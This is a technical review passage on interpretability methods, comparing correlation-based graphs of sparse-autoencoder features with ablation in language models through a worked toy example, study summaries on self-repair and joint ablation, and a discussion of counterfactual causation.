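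To set the cutoff for Pearson correlation, an experimenter read short descriptions of paired features and judged whether they meant the same thing. The experimenter then checked pairs with lower correlations if they did, or higher ones if they didn't, and settled on a cutoff of about 0.95. The resulting chains of features can be long, such as one for the word "panic" and related ideas that ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. At most layers, though, more than half of the features had no partner above the cutoff. The other measures revealed different patterns. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia fired almost only when two layer-1 features did, one for places in the Baltic region and the other for names connected with Estonia.

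A cutoff of 0.95 works for deciding whether two features represent the same thing, but it is too strict for a graph of influence, where a feature may have many causes that each account for a little of its variation. Balcells and colleagues describe their graph as primarily correlational, and they found in ablation checks that high similarity was only a weak sign of a causal effect.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) later objected, in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, that correlations require considerable data. They instead compare the directions of SAE features, which requires only the SAE's weights. Droste and colleagues point out that similar directions, unlike a correlation, do not even show that two features are active on the same tokens.

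### The case for a correlational reference

The most obvious advantage of correlation is that it takes less compute than ablation. Balcells and colleagues obtained all their pairs from one pass over the tokens. Ablation would take 270,336 passes, one for each feature in the first eleven layers, although each pass would only need to run as far as the next layer. Comparing the features also takes compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, but it requires no further runs of the language model.

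Spearman's coefficient loses part of this advantage at large scale. Pearson correlation needs only running sums, which a program can update after each batch of tokens, but ranking a unit's activations requires all of them. Balcells and colleagues calculated that their dataset contained 3 trillion feature activations, too many to store. A researcher who wants ranks can use fewer tokens, approximate the ranks by sorting values into bins, or store only the nonzero activations. Droste and colleagues store the 64 most active features per token for their own score.

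A correlational graph also uses only states that the network reaches on real inputs. It needs no replacement value, so the result cannot be an artefact of choosing one. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* gives an example. Zeroing one attention head lowered an SAE feature's activation by 57 per cent, which made the head look like the feature's main source. Setting the head's output to its mean instead raised the activation by 7 per cent. The post's explanation for the difference is that no head's output had been exactly zero during training.

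The most interesting argument for correlation involves redundancy. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough to drive a later unit, ablating just one does not affect the later unit. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their ablation checks, where a "sibling" feature could keep the later one active. Both siblings correlate with the later unit, so a correlational graph includes an edge from each to the later unit. A small example makes it easier to see whether correlation detects their influence or just happens to give the right answer.

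### A worked example

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution. Layer 1 has four units:

a = x₁, b = x₁ + 0.5x₂, g₁ = g₂ = ReLU(x₁)

Layer 2 has three:

c = a, e = b − a, f = max(g₁, g₂)

Pairing each layer-1 unit with each layer-2 unit gives twelve possible edges. An edge is true if the earlier unit appears in the later unit's equation, so five are true: a→c, a→e, b→e, g₁→f and g₂→f.

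The ablation effect in the table is the average absolute change in the later unit when the earlier one is set to zero, divided by the later unit's standard deviation, which is 1 for c, 0.5 for e and 0.584 for f. The changes have to be absolute because a and b are positive as often as negative, so the signed changes average zero and the rule from the previous section would give an empty graph.

| Pair | True edge? | Spearman's ρ | Effect of zero ablation |
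|---|---|---|---|
| a→c | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| a→e | Yes | 0.00 | 1.60 |
| a→f | No | 0.94 | 0 |
| b→c | No | 0.89 | 0 |
| b→e | Yes | 0.43 | 1.78 |
| b→f | No | 0.82 | 0 |
| g₁→c and g₂→c | No | 0.94 each | 0 |
| g₁→e and g₂→e | No | 0.00 each | 0 |
| g₁→f and g₂→f | Yes | 1.00 each | 0 |

The correlation graph, with a cutoff of 0.5, has eight edges, three of them true. The zero-ablation graph, with a cutoff of 0.25 standard deviations, has three edges, all true. The two graphs share only the edge a→c. The structural Hamming distance from the true graph is 7 for correlation and 2 for ablation, both smaller than the distance of 9 between the two graphs.

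Ablation gives the same three edges at any cutoff from just above 0 to 0.79. For correlation, a cutoff of 0.4 would add the true edge b→e and keep all five false ones. A cutoff of 0.95 would remove the false edges and leave three true ones, but only because b contains a good deal of x₂.

### A common cause

Units b and c are strongly correlated because both depend on x₁. The variance of b is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and its covariance with c is 1, so their Pearson correlation is 1/√1.25 = 0.894. For two normal variables with Pearson correlation r, Spearman's coefficient is (6/π)·arcsin(r/2), which here gives 0.886.

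But c does not depend on b, so setting b to zero leaves c unchanged on every input. The other false edges have the same explanation. For instance, a and f both carry x₁, and ReLU preserves its order except for ties at zero. Since a has no zeros and half of f's values are zero, the formula for ρ_max gives their exact coefficient, √(1 − 0.5³) ≈ 0.94.

Raising the cutoff does not solve this problem in general. If b were x₁ + 0.1x₂, its coefficient with c would be 0.99, above even the cutoff of Balcells and colleagues, and ablating b would still leave c unchanged. More data would not help either, because the correlation is real and would only be estimated more precisely. In a trained network, every unit depends on the input, so common causes are everywhere.

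### Cancellation

The opposite error occurs between a and e. In terms of the inputs, e is (x₁ + 0.5x₂) − x₁ = 0.5x₂. It is independent of a, so their correlation is 0 by any measure, even though a appears in the equation for e with a coefficient of −1.

On the input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.4, e is 0.2. Setting a to zero raises e to 1.2, because nothing then cancels the x₁ in b. In general, the ablation changes e by x₁, whose average absolute value is √(2/π) = 0.798. Dividing by e's standard deviation of 0.5 gives 1.60. The effect is so large partly because the cancellation keeps e within a narrow range when the network runs without ablation.

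The common cause and the cancellation are two forms of the same error. When a researcher fits a straight line to predict a later unit from one earlier unit, the slope includes the influence of everything else that varies with the earlier unit. For b and c, the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and it comes entirely from a, which has an effect of 1 on c and rises by 0.8 on average when b rises by 1. For a and e, the slope is 0, the sum of −1 from a itself and +1 from b, which rises by 1 on average when a rises by 1. Guo and colleagues call the contribution from other units the omitted-variable term. It is one of three terms that separate a probe's prediction from the first-order effect of an intervention, and the other two are zero in these two linear cases.

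Causal discovery excludes such cancellations with the faithfulness assumption, which holds that neither exact cancellation nor determinism hides a causal influence. (Circuit faithfulness is a different concept, which concerns how well a subgraph preserves the network's output.) *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) uses Spearman's coefficient to measure how strongly a dataset satisfies the assumption. The measure is the largest cutoff that the coefficient, with or without other variables held fixed, exceeds for exactly those pairs that should be dependent according to the true graph. The worked example has no such cutoff, because a and e should be dependent but their coefficient is 0. The paper also finds that discovery quickly gets harder as graphs become larger and denser, which is discouraging for graphs of neural networks.

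A reference graph built from pairwise correlations fails here because the correlations don't hold b fixed. When b is fixed, any rise in a lowers e by the same amount, so the recorded activations do contain evidence of a's influence on e.

The other true edge that correlation misses is b→e, where the cancellation is partial. Only the x₂ part of b reaches e, and that part accounts for a fifth of b's variance, so ρ is just 0.43. But ablating b changes e by 1.78 standard deviations on average, the largest effect in the table. A unit can strongly affect another and still correlate weakly with it when most of the first unit's variation cancels out downstream.

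### Redundancy

Ablation misses the edges g₁→f and g₂→f. Since g₁ and g₂ are always equal, setting one to zero leaves the other as the maximum, and f never changes. Setting both to zero reduces f to zero, an average drop of 0.68 standard deviations. Ablating units in pairs would therefore find the redundancy, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units.

The effect of ablating g₁ also depends on the replacement value. The mean of g₁ is 1/√(2π) = 0.399. When x₁ is negative, both g-units are normally zero, so setting g₁ to its mean raises f from 0 to 0.399. When x₁ is above 0.399, g₂ is already larger and f stays the same. Over all inputs, f rises by 0.231 on average, or 0.40 standard deviations, which is above the cutoff. Replacing g₁ with its value on another random input has a slightly larger effect of 0.48 standard deviations.

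The means of a and b are zero, so mean ablation gives the same results as zero ablation for those units. It therefore finds all five true edges and no false ones. This is partly luck, because about 86 per cent of its effect on f comes from inputs on which g₁ and g₂ are both off, so it mostly detects f's response to a signal that should be absent. If f were ReLU(max(g₁, g₂) − 0.5), an injected value of 0.399 would be too small to change f, and mean ablation would miss both edges. Resampling would still sometimes insert a large enough value.

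Correlation gives both edges a coefficient of 1. It would give the same coefficients if f were the average of g₁ and g₂, or if f were equal to g₁ alone, in which case g₂→f would be false. No undisturbed run can distinguish these possibilities, because g₁ and g₂ never differ. This is an example of what Guo and colleagues proved, that recorded activations don't determine the network's response in directions where the activations never vary. The correlational graph has the right edges for f here because g₁ and g₂ resemble f, and the same reliance on resemblance makes it wrongly connect b to c.

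Measuring what g₁ contributes separately from g₂ requires states that no input produces, such as g₁ = 0 with g₂ = 1. Ablation creates these states, which is a fair objection to using it to describe normal operation. Correlation is computed only from states that inputs do produce, so it cannot separate the two contributions.

### Indirect influence

If we add a third layer with one unit, h = c, the only true edge into h is c→h, because only c appears in its equation. A correlational graph with the same cutoff has six edges into h, one from every earlier unit except e. Their coefficients are 1 for a and c, 0.94 for g₁, g₂ and f, and 0.89 for b.

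Zero ablation gives two edges, c→h and a→h, each with an effect of 0.80. The a→h edge reflects a's total effect on h, which runs through c. Both reference graphs include this edge, but that is not evidence of a direct connection from a to h.

Path patching would remove the indirect edge, because h does not change while c stays at its clean value. The statistical counterpart is partial correlation, which measures the correlation that remains between two variables when a third is held fixed. It fails here because c is an exact copy of a, so holding c fixed also fixes a and leaves the partial correlation undefined. Features that pass from layer to layer almost unchanged, like those in the "panic" chain, cause a similar problem, because holding one fixed leaves little variation in the others from which to estimate a direct link.

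## How well observational scores predict ablation effects in practice

The worked example packs a common cause, a cancellation and a redundancy into seven units, so it doesn't show how often correlation and ablation disagree in a trained network. Several studies have measured this, and most of them record how ablation changes the network's output. A few ablate one unit and record how another responds, which is what an edge in a causal graph represents. The two kinds of results are not interchangeable, because a unit can strongly change a later unit that has little influence on the output.

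### Feature triples in two language models

The largest test of edges is the Pythia-160M experiment by Droste and colleagues, in which 14.5 per cent of 262,735 candidate triples had strong ablation effects. Each triple consists of a state feature s from the residual stream after layer 7, an update feature u from the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target feature t from the residual stream after layer 8. They ranked the triples by an interaction score:

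score = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / std(t)

Here E[t | s, u] is the target's mean activation on tokens where s and u are both active. Suppose t averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.3 when s is active, 0.4 when u is active and 2.0 when both are. The numerator is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4, so t is much more active when both are active than it would be if the separate increases seen with s and u simply added.

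To test a triple, they took tokens where s and u were both active, subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output, and measured t again. The threshold for a strong effect was two of t's standard deviations, which is easier to reach when t is rarely active. A feature that fires with constant strength on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 3 per cent of that strength, so a fall of just over 6 per cent counts as a strong effect.

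The 14.5 per cent is hard to interpret as the hit rate of an observational score, because choosing the candidates also involved an intervention, removing the whole MLP output. On each token, the candidates were the triples with the largest product of s, u and the change in t caused by that removal. The paper also reports no hit rate for random triples, so we can't tell how much the screening helped.

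The main comparison is with decoder cosine similarity, which measures how closely two features' directions align. Both the s–t and the u–t cosine were below 0.7 in 88.0 per cent of the strong triples, and below 0.4 in 62.1 per cent. But only 3,211 triples in the whole list, or 1.2 per cent, had a u–t cosine of at least 0.7, and 70.2 per cent of those had strong effects. A high u–t cosine is therefore a good sign of a strong effect, but only 6 per cent of the strong triples had a cosine that high.

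The experiment's structure partly explains this precision. The network adds the MLP output to the residual stream, and the SAE reads t from the sum. Removing u changes t's score, before the SAE selects its most active features, by u's activation times the dot product of u's direction with t's encoder weights. The ablation therefore tests how two SAEs divide up the same sum more than how the network computes. It also doesn't compare u's effect with and without s, so it cannot confirm that u and s act jointly.

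In a smaller test, the effect did have to pass through one of the network's own computations. Droste and colleagues took the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of s and u, ablated s, and measured u, which the MLP computes from the residual stream. In 91.9 per cent of pairs u responded strongly, with a median effect of 40.6 standard deviations. The top of such a ranking can evidently predict ablation effects very reliably, although this test also lacks a comparison with random pairs.

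The results for Gemma-3-4B are weaker evidence against cosine. Droste and colleagues ablated only the 30,000 triples, out of 231,198, that ranked highest on the interaction score, and 12,139 of them (40 per cent) had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6 per cent of these strong triples, and below 0.4 in only 18.9 per cent. The 30,000 triples with the highest u–t cosines included 68.2 per cent of the strong triples. Since 87 per cent of the list was not tested, the number of strong triples that either ranking missed is unknown. The test also puts cosine at a disadvantage, because it includes only triples that ranked highly on the interaction score.

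### Transistors in a microprocessor

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) avoided this selection problem by perturbing every distinct transistor in a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. Like a neural network, the simulated chip is deterministic and an experimenter can record all of it. Its wiring diagram shows which transistors are connected but not the direction of influence between them, so Wang and Kording used the effects of the perturbations as ground truth.

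They recorded the chip while it ran the game Donkey Kong and divided the recording into periods of 128 half-clocks, the chip's basic time steps. Halfway through each period, they perturbed one transistor and drew an edge to every other transistor whose state differed from the undisturbed run within the next half-clock. The short window excludes most indirect effects. In the first period, about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, less than 1 per cent.

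They then scored five methods on undisturbed recordings. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence between two transistors. Granger causality tests whether one transistor's past improves the prediction of another's future. VAR-LiNGAM fits a linear model over time and infers causal direction from noise that isn't normally distributed. Another method is a transformer that they trained on perturbation results from the other half of the chip. The table gives the Donkey Kong results, both as an average over five test periods and for the period in which most methods did worst.

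| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC | AUROC, half-clocks 512–640 | AUPRC, half-clocks 512–640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Granger causality | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Trained transformer | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

Correlation ranks pairs far better than chance, but most of the pairs it ranks highly are not true edges. Its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.13. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of true edges, about 0.01 here. Correlation looks better when measured by AUROC, the area under the ROC curve.

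Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a direct test of rank correlation as a reference, because transistor states are binary and Spearman's coefficient equals Pearson's for binary variables. Wang and Kording counted each direction of a pair separately, which put correlation at a disadvantage because it gives both directions the same score. In a neural network, knowing the order of the layers would remove this disadvantage and roughly double correlation's precision, but it would still be well below that of the trained transformer.

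The edges also changed over time. Perturbing transistor 452 affected much of the chip at half-clock 960 but very little at half-clocks 704 and 832. A correlation over a whole period averages over such changes, while a perturbation measures effects at one moment. The same mismatch arises in language models when researchers compute correlations over a large body of text but ablate on a few prompts.

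The transformer's results show that the undisturbed recordings contain much more causal information than the standard methods extract. The transformer also reached AUPRCs of 0.44 and 0.49 on two games absent from its training data. However, it needed thousands of perturbations to learn to recognize causal pairs on this chip.

### Matched features that never fire

The remaining studies measure effects on the output. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy network that compresses 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and reconstructs 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on the 8-dimensional activations and matched each of the 22 inputs to the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity to that input's direction. This score compares directions, not activations, but researchers use it much like a correlation, to decide what each feature represents.

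Bal then ablated each matched feature while only its input was active, and divided the drop in the corresponding output by the average change in the other outputs. The logarithm of this ratio, called the feature's causal specificity, had a correlation of 0.657 with the cosine across both SAEs. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were inert, meaning that each never fired in 500 samples containing its input, so ablating it could not change anything. In a degraded SAE, which allowed 13 features to be active at once instead of 4, 17 were inert.

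Most of the 17 were bad matches. Bal's abstract describes the 17 as 77 per cent of the features that passed the usual cosine threshold of 0.90, but that cannot be right. The paper's text names only one of them as passing, and only about 11 per cent of matches in degraded SAEs of this type passed. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results reproducible. This time 18 of the degraded SAE's matches passed the threshold and 3 of those were inert, compared with 2 of 22 for the good SAE.

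All five of these inert matches had the same cause. The toy network stores some pairs of inputs in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for the pair, which fires for only one of the two inputs but scores as an almost perfect match for both because the absolute cosine ignores sign. Keeping the sign or checking whether the feature ever fires for the matched input would have exposed all five. Among the features that did fire, the correlation between cosine and log specificity was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the degraded one.

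The inert features could still affect the output when Bal forced them on in the negative direction. Ablation cannot detect this influence because it only removes existing activity.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with 16 prompts each. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches never fired. The median specificity was 1.63, compared with 134 for the toy network's good SAE. A specificity of 1 means that an ablation affects its target no more than anything else.

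### Ranking features by their effect on the output

Guo and colleagues tested scores computed from recorded activations on four language models and eleven tasks, with the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. For each selected feature, they compared the measured effect of zero ablation with the effects predicted by a linear probe and by the gradient of the output. Where ablation had any effect, the probe predicted its sign correctly in 17 to 35 per cent of cases and the gradient in 91 to 97 per cent.

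Guessing would have been right half the time. The probe did worse, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a clear gradient effect, but the probe predicted zero or close to zero for them. Almost all of those features never fired at the final token position, which is the only position the probe reads.

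The probe overestimated the size of the effects as well. Guo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a small multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. The median probe coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the measured response, depending on the model.

The scores also often put the features in the wrong order. In 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest steering response first 16 times. FDFI, a feature-importance statistic computed from recorded activations, did so three times, and the probe coefficient once. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked afterwards, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

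A gradient is not an observational score, and it is accurate only near the activations where it is computed. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was badly wrong for most features.

Gradients are also of limited use when they come from a different function. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a small classifier to detect sentiment from GPT-2 Small's SAE features. They used three attribution methods to score how much each of 116 features contributed to the classifier's output. Then they steered each feature in GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The size of the attribution had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, although the three methods had rank correlations of 0.42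 to 0.80 with one another. All three methods were applied to the classifier, which plays no part in GPT-2's own computation, so their agreement is weak evidence about GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that inactive features can distort such comparisons. Many features with high average scores were inactive in any given sentence, so ablating them had no effect. With these features included, scores computed for each sentence seemed to predict ablation effects much better than scores averaged over sentences, with mean rank correlations of 0.41 and −0.27 for a linear classifier. Among active features, the averaged scores did at least as well, at 0.29 against 0.20 for the per-sentence scores.

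Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports a negative correlation between how selective an SAE feature is for a particular name and how much ablating it matters. The features came from GPT-2 Small, tested on completing sentences about Mary and John. Ablating such a feature lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits (units of the model's raw scores), from an average of 3.7. With fifteen ablated together, the model was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts. The correlation was −0.56 across only ten features. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with no relationship.

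In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of neurons in five language models. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of them. They first used ablation and several control tasks to select one to nine attention heads per model. Within those heads, they ranked neurons (single dimensions of a head's output) by how much ablating each one lowered the probability of the correct answer. The other ranking used information gain, which measures how well a neuron's activation distinguishes these prompts from arithmetic questions.

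The information-gain and ablation rankings put the same neuron first in one model. In three models, their top neurons were different but in the same head, and in one they were in different heads. In one of those three models, only one head had survived the selection, so the top neurons had to be in the same head. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry the same signal, but they ablated neurons one at a time and so could not test this. Information gain also uses only the activation at the final position of the prompt, while the ablation covers every position.

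### Choosing features and choosing examples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. They ran each of five models twice on every question, once with its own reasoning and once without, and measured how much the SAE features active at the answer position overlapped between the two runs. They then ablated the shared features in the run without reasoning and recorded the drop in the answer's probability.

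Overlap hardly predicted the size of the drop. Of the 60 average rank correlations (three overlap measures on four datasets for each of the five models), 57 were between 0 and 0.20. A question with above-median overlap had a 54 per cent chance of an above-median drop, where 50 per cent would mean no relationship.

But overlap was very good at picking out features with large effects. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ablating the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.94 on average, while ablating random active features that were not shared lowered it by 0.14 to 0.18. This is compatible with the rank correlations because they compare questions, while the ablations compare features within a question. The comparison between features matters more for a causal graph.

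The low correlations also have a statistical cause. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the median drop in probability was 1.00, the largest possible, so there was little variation to predict. The effects of ablating the shared features were also only partly stable, with an average correlation of 0.64 between the runs with and without reasoning. Ablating the same number of the most active features lowered the probability by just as much, so the success in picking out features has a simpler explanation than shared reasoning.

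### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement between observational scores and ablation effects comes from comparing measurements of different things. A score for the final position cannot predict the effect of an ablation elsewhere in the prompt, and a score for a classifier may not apply to the language model it was trained on. Researchers can avoid both problems by matching the positions, inputs and output before comparing the two. They can also check that a unit fires on those inputs.

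Such matching would not remove all disagreement. In the microprocessor, Wang and Kording recorded and perturbed the same transistors in the same periods, and correlation still ranked many false pairs above true ones. Common causes and cancellation can produce such errors, as in the worked example. Redundancy can also hide a real influence from ablation, so a high observational score is not always wrong when the ablation effect in these studies is low.

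The correlation between a score and ablation effects also depends on which units are compared. A score might separate active features from inactive ones perfectly but rank the active ones at random. Its correlation with ablation effects would then be high over all features, because ablating inactive features has no effect, but zero over active features alone. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which units the researcher included, and a single figure for how well observational scores predict ablation effects would mean very little.

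### When a correlational screen is good enough

A correlational screen is most useful when the researcher will ablate everything it selects. False candidates then waste only computing time, so a hit rate of 14.5 per cent may be acceptable. Missed edges are worse, because later ablations never test them. To estimate how many true edges the screen rejected, the researcher therefore needs to ablate a random sample of the rejects.

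That sample may have to be large. If none of 300 randomly chosen rejected candidates shows an effect, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all rejected candidates have one. In the Pythia experiment, the filters reduced 199 million candidate triples to 262,735. If 1 per cent of the rejected triples had effects, the filters would have missed nearly 2 million edges, about 50 times the number of strong effects that Droste and colleagues found.

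Screening also saves less computing time than it might seem to, because the number of ablation runs does not depend on the number of targets. A screen that rejects 99 per cent of edges but leaves each source unit with one candidate target saves no runs. A screen saves computing time only if it removes whole source units or reduces the number of inputs on which the researcher tests them.

Gradients can help select which units to ablate when the aim is to find those that affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the whole direction of a linear probe from the residual stream changed a model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of test statements. Ablating the 16 SAE features closest to that direction changed it on 6.8 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for random features. Ablating 16 features that were close to the direction and also had large gradients changed it on 12.1 per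 cent.

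## When ablation gives the wrong graph

Ablation can be wrong about an edge for four reasons: networks compensate for missing units, an effect can persist when one of its causes is removed, the replacement value influences the result, and tiny changes near a cutoff can add or remove edges. So when ablation and correlation disagree about an edge, the correlation isn't necessarily wrong, though researchers usually assume it is.

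### Self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* reported in 2022 that some attention heads in GPT-2 Small act as backups for others. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts and compared its direct and total effects on the score of the model's top answer. The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

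*The Hydra Effect* reports two responses to ablating a layer of a Chinchilla model. In its examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout.

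Later studies found the same behaviour at the level of individual attention heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in later layers, but a small, noticeable change in the output remained. *Copy Suppression* (2023) returned to the task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about Mary and John. When three heads that copy the correct name were removed, two heads that suppress names the model is already predicting accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

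*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows that single measurements can be badly misleading on this task. Removing the three name-copying heads lowered the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Also freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57.

Self-repair distorts a graph of units less than it distorts a ranking of units by their effect on the output. Ablating a name-copying head changes what its backup heads do, so the graph has edges from that head to its backups. But the graph may lack the edge from the head to a later unit that receives their combined signal, as with g₁, g₂ and f in the worked example.

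The edges to the backups could themselves be artefacts, if the backups respond only to damage that never occurs in normal use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are not. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved the core gradually from its value on one statement to its value on the partner statement and measured the contribution E of later units to the verdict:

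E(λ) = own + γλ

The dose λ is +1 when the core has its normal value, 0 halfway, and −1 when it has the partner's value. The units' responses to λ were close to straight lines, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. A unit that switches on only after a failure should instead stay flat until most of the signal has gone. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those 68, the slope was negative, meaning the unit shifted towards supporting the correct verdict as the core's signal weakened.

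On this account, the compensating unit always depends on the core and ablation only makes the dependence visible, so the edge between them is real. However, the evidence is limited to one kind of question and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights link them to words for truth or falsity. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task also followed a line.

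### Removing several units at once

The obvious remedy for self-repair is to ablate the backups too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name-copying heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied transformers that reverse or sort sequences and found that ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating each one alone.

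Ablating components in combination is difficult because there are so many combinations. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and there are far more SAE features than heads. Ablating every pair of features in Kendiukhov's exhaustive study of Geneformer would take about four years, roughly 2,000 times as long as ablating them one at a time.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids the search by starting from a set of units that the researcher already suspects has backups. It measures each remaining unit's effect with that set present and with it removed, then ranks the units by how much the effect grows. The number of runs is therefore proportional to the number of candidates. When the starting set was the three name-copying heads, the ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation.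 The area fell to 0.40 with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the researcher has to know which set to start from. In twelve further tests on other groups of heads, the growth in effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of how much damage each head repaired.

Ablating more units does not always produce a larger effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small lowered its preference for the correct name by 3.68 logits, less than ablating only the 26 heads of the published circuit. Evidently, some of the other 118 heads lower that preference when the circuit is ablated.

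### Causes that make no difference

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that the problem with self-repair lies in the idea of causation behind ablation, rather than in practical difficulties that better experiments could remove. Ablation counts A as a cause of B if B would have been different without A. This is the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1970s. Lewis recognised that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

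In the standard example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breakage does not depend on either throw individually. Something similar happens in a network when a unit saturates. Suppose B is the logistic function of 8A₁ + 8A₂ − 4, and both A₁ and A₂ are 1. B is then almost exactly 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers B only to 0.98, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.02. An ablation graph with any ordinary cutoff therefore has no edge from A₁ or A₂ to B.

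If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first, her throw preempts his. In the same way, a main attention head can preempt a backup head. If the backup is perfect, the effect survives the removal of either head, so single ablation would find no edge from either to the effect. Mueller writes that single ablation would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup, but this happens in practice because real backups are incomplete.

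*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a natural response to preemption, which is to ask whether the effect would depend on the cause without the backup process. Joseph Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts, makes this precise. A set of variables X is a cause of an outcome if changing X while holding some other variables at their actual values prevents the outcome, and no smaller subset of X meets this condition. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause.

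Researchers already do this when they freeze backups at their normal outputs or use path patching. But it does not help with overdetermination. When both rocks hit at once, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle if his throw is held fixed and the other is removed. Only the two throws together meet the definition, so researchers again need joint ablation to find them.

### Chains of edges

Mueller also points out that counterfactual dependence need not be transitive. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

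We can write this as a network. Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, let B = A be the ducking, and let C = 1 − A(1 − B) be survival. When the boulder falls, all three are 1. Ablating B changes C from 1 to 0. Ablating A changes B but leaves C at 1. The graph therefore has edges from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. This is correct as a graph of total effects, but it would be a mistake to infer from the two edges that A makes a difference to C.

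According to Halpern, the inference is safe if A can produce every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Mueller thinks single neurons, heads and SAE features will seldom meet these conditions, because many units feed into each one and many paths bypass it. *Skill Path* (2024) proposes testing the whole path A→B→C along with its two edges. In the hiker example, the path would pass this test. If only B responds to the boulder's absence while C still receives A = 1, the hiker does not duck and C falls to 0. The path carries an influence, but the total effect of A on C is still zero because the boulder also acts directly on C.

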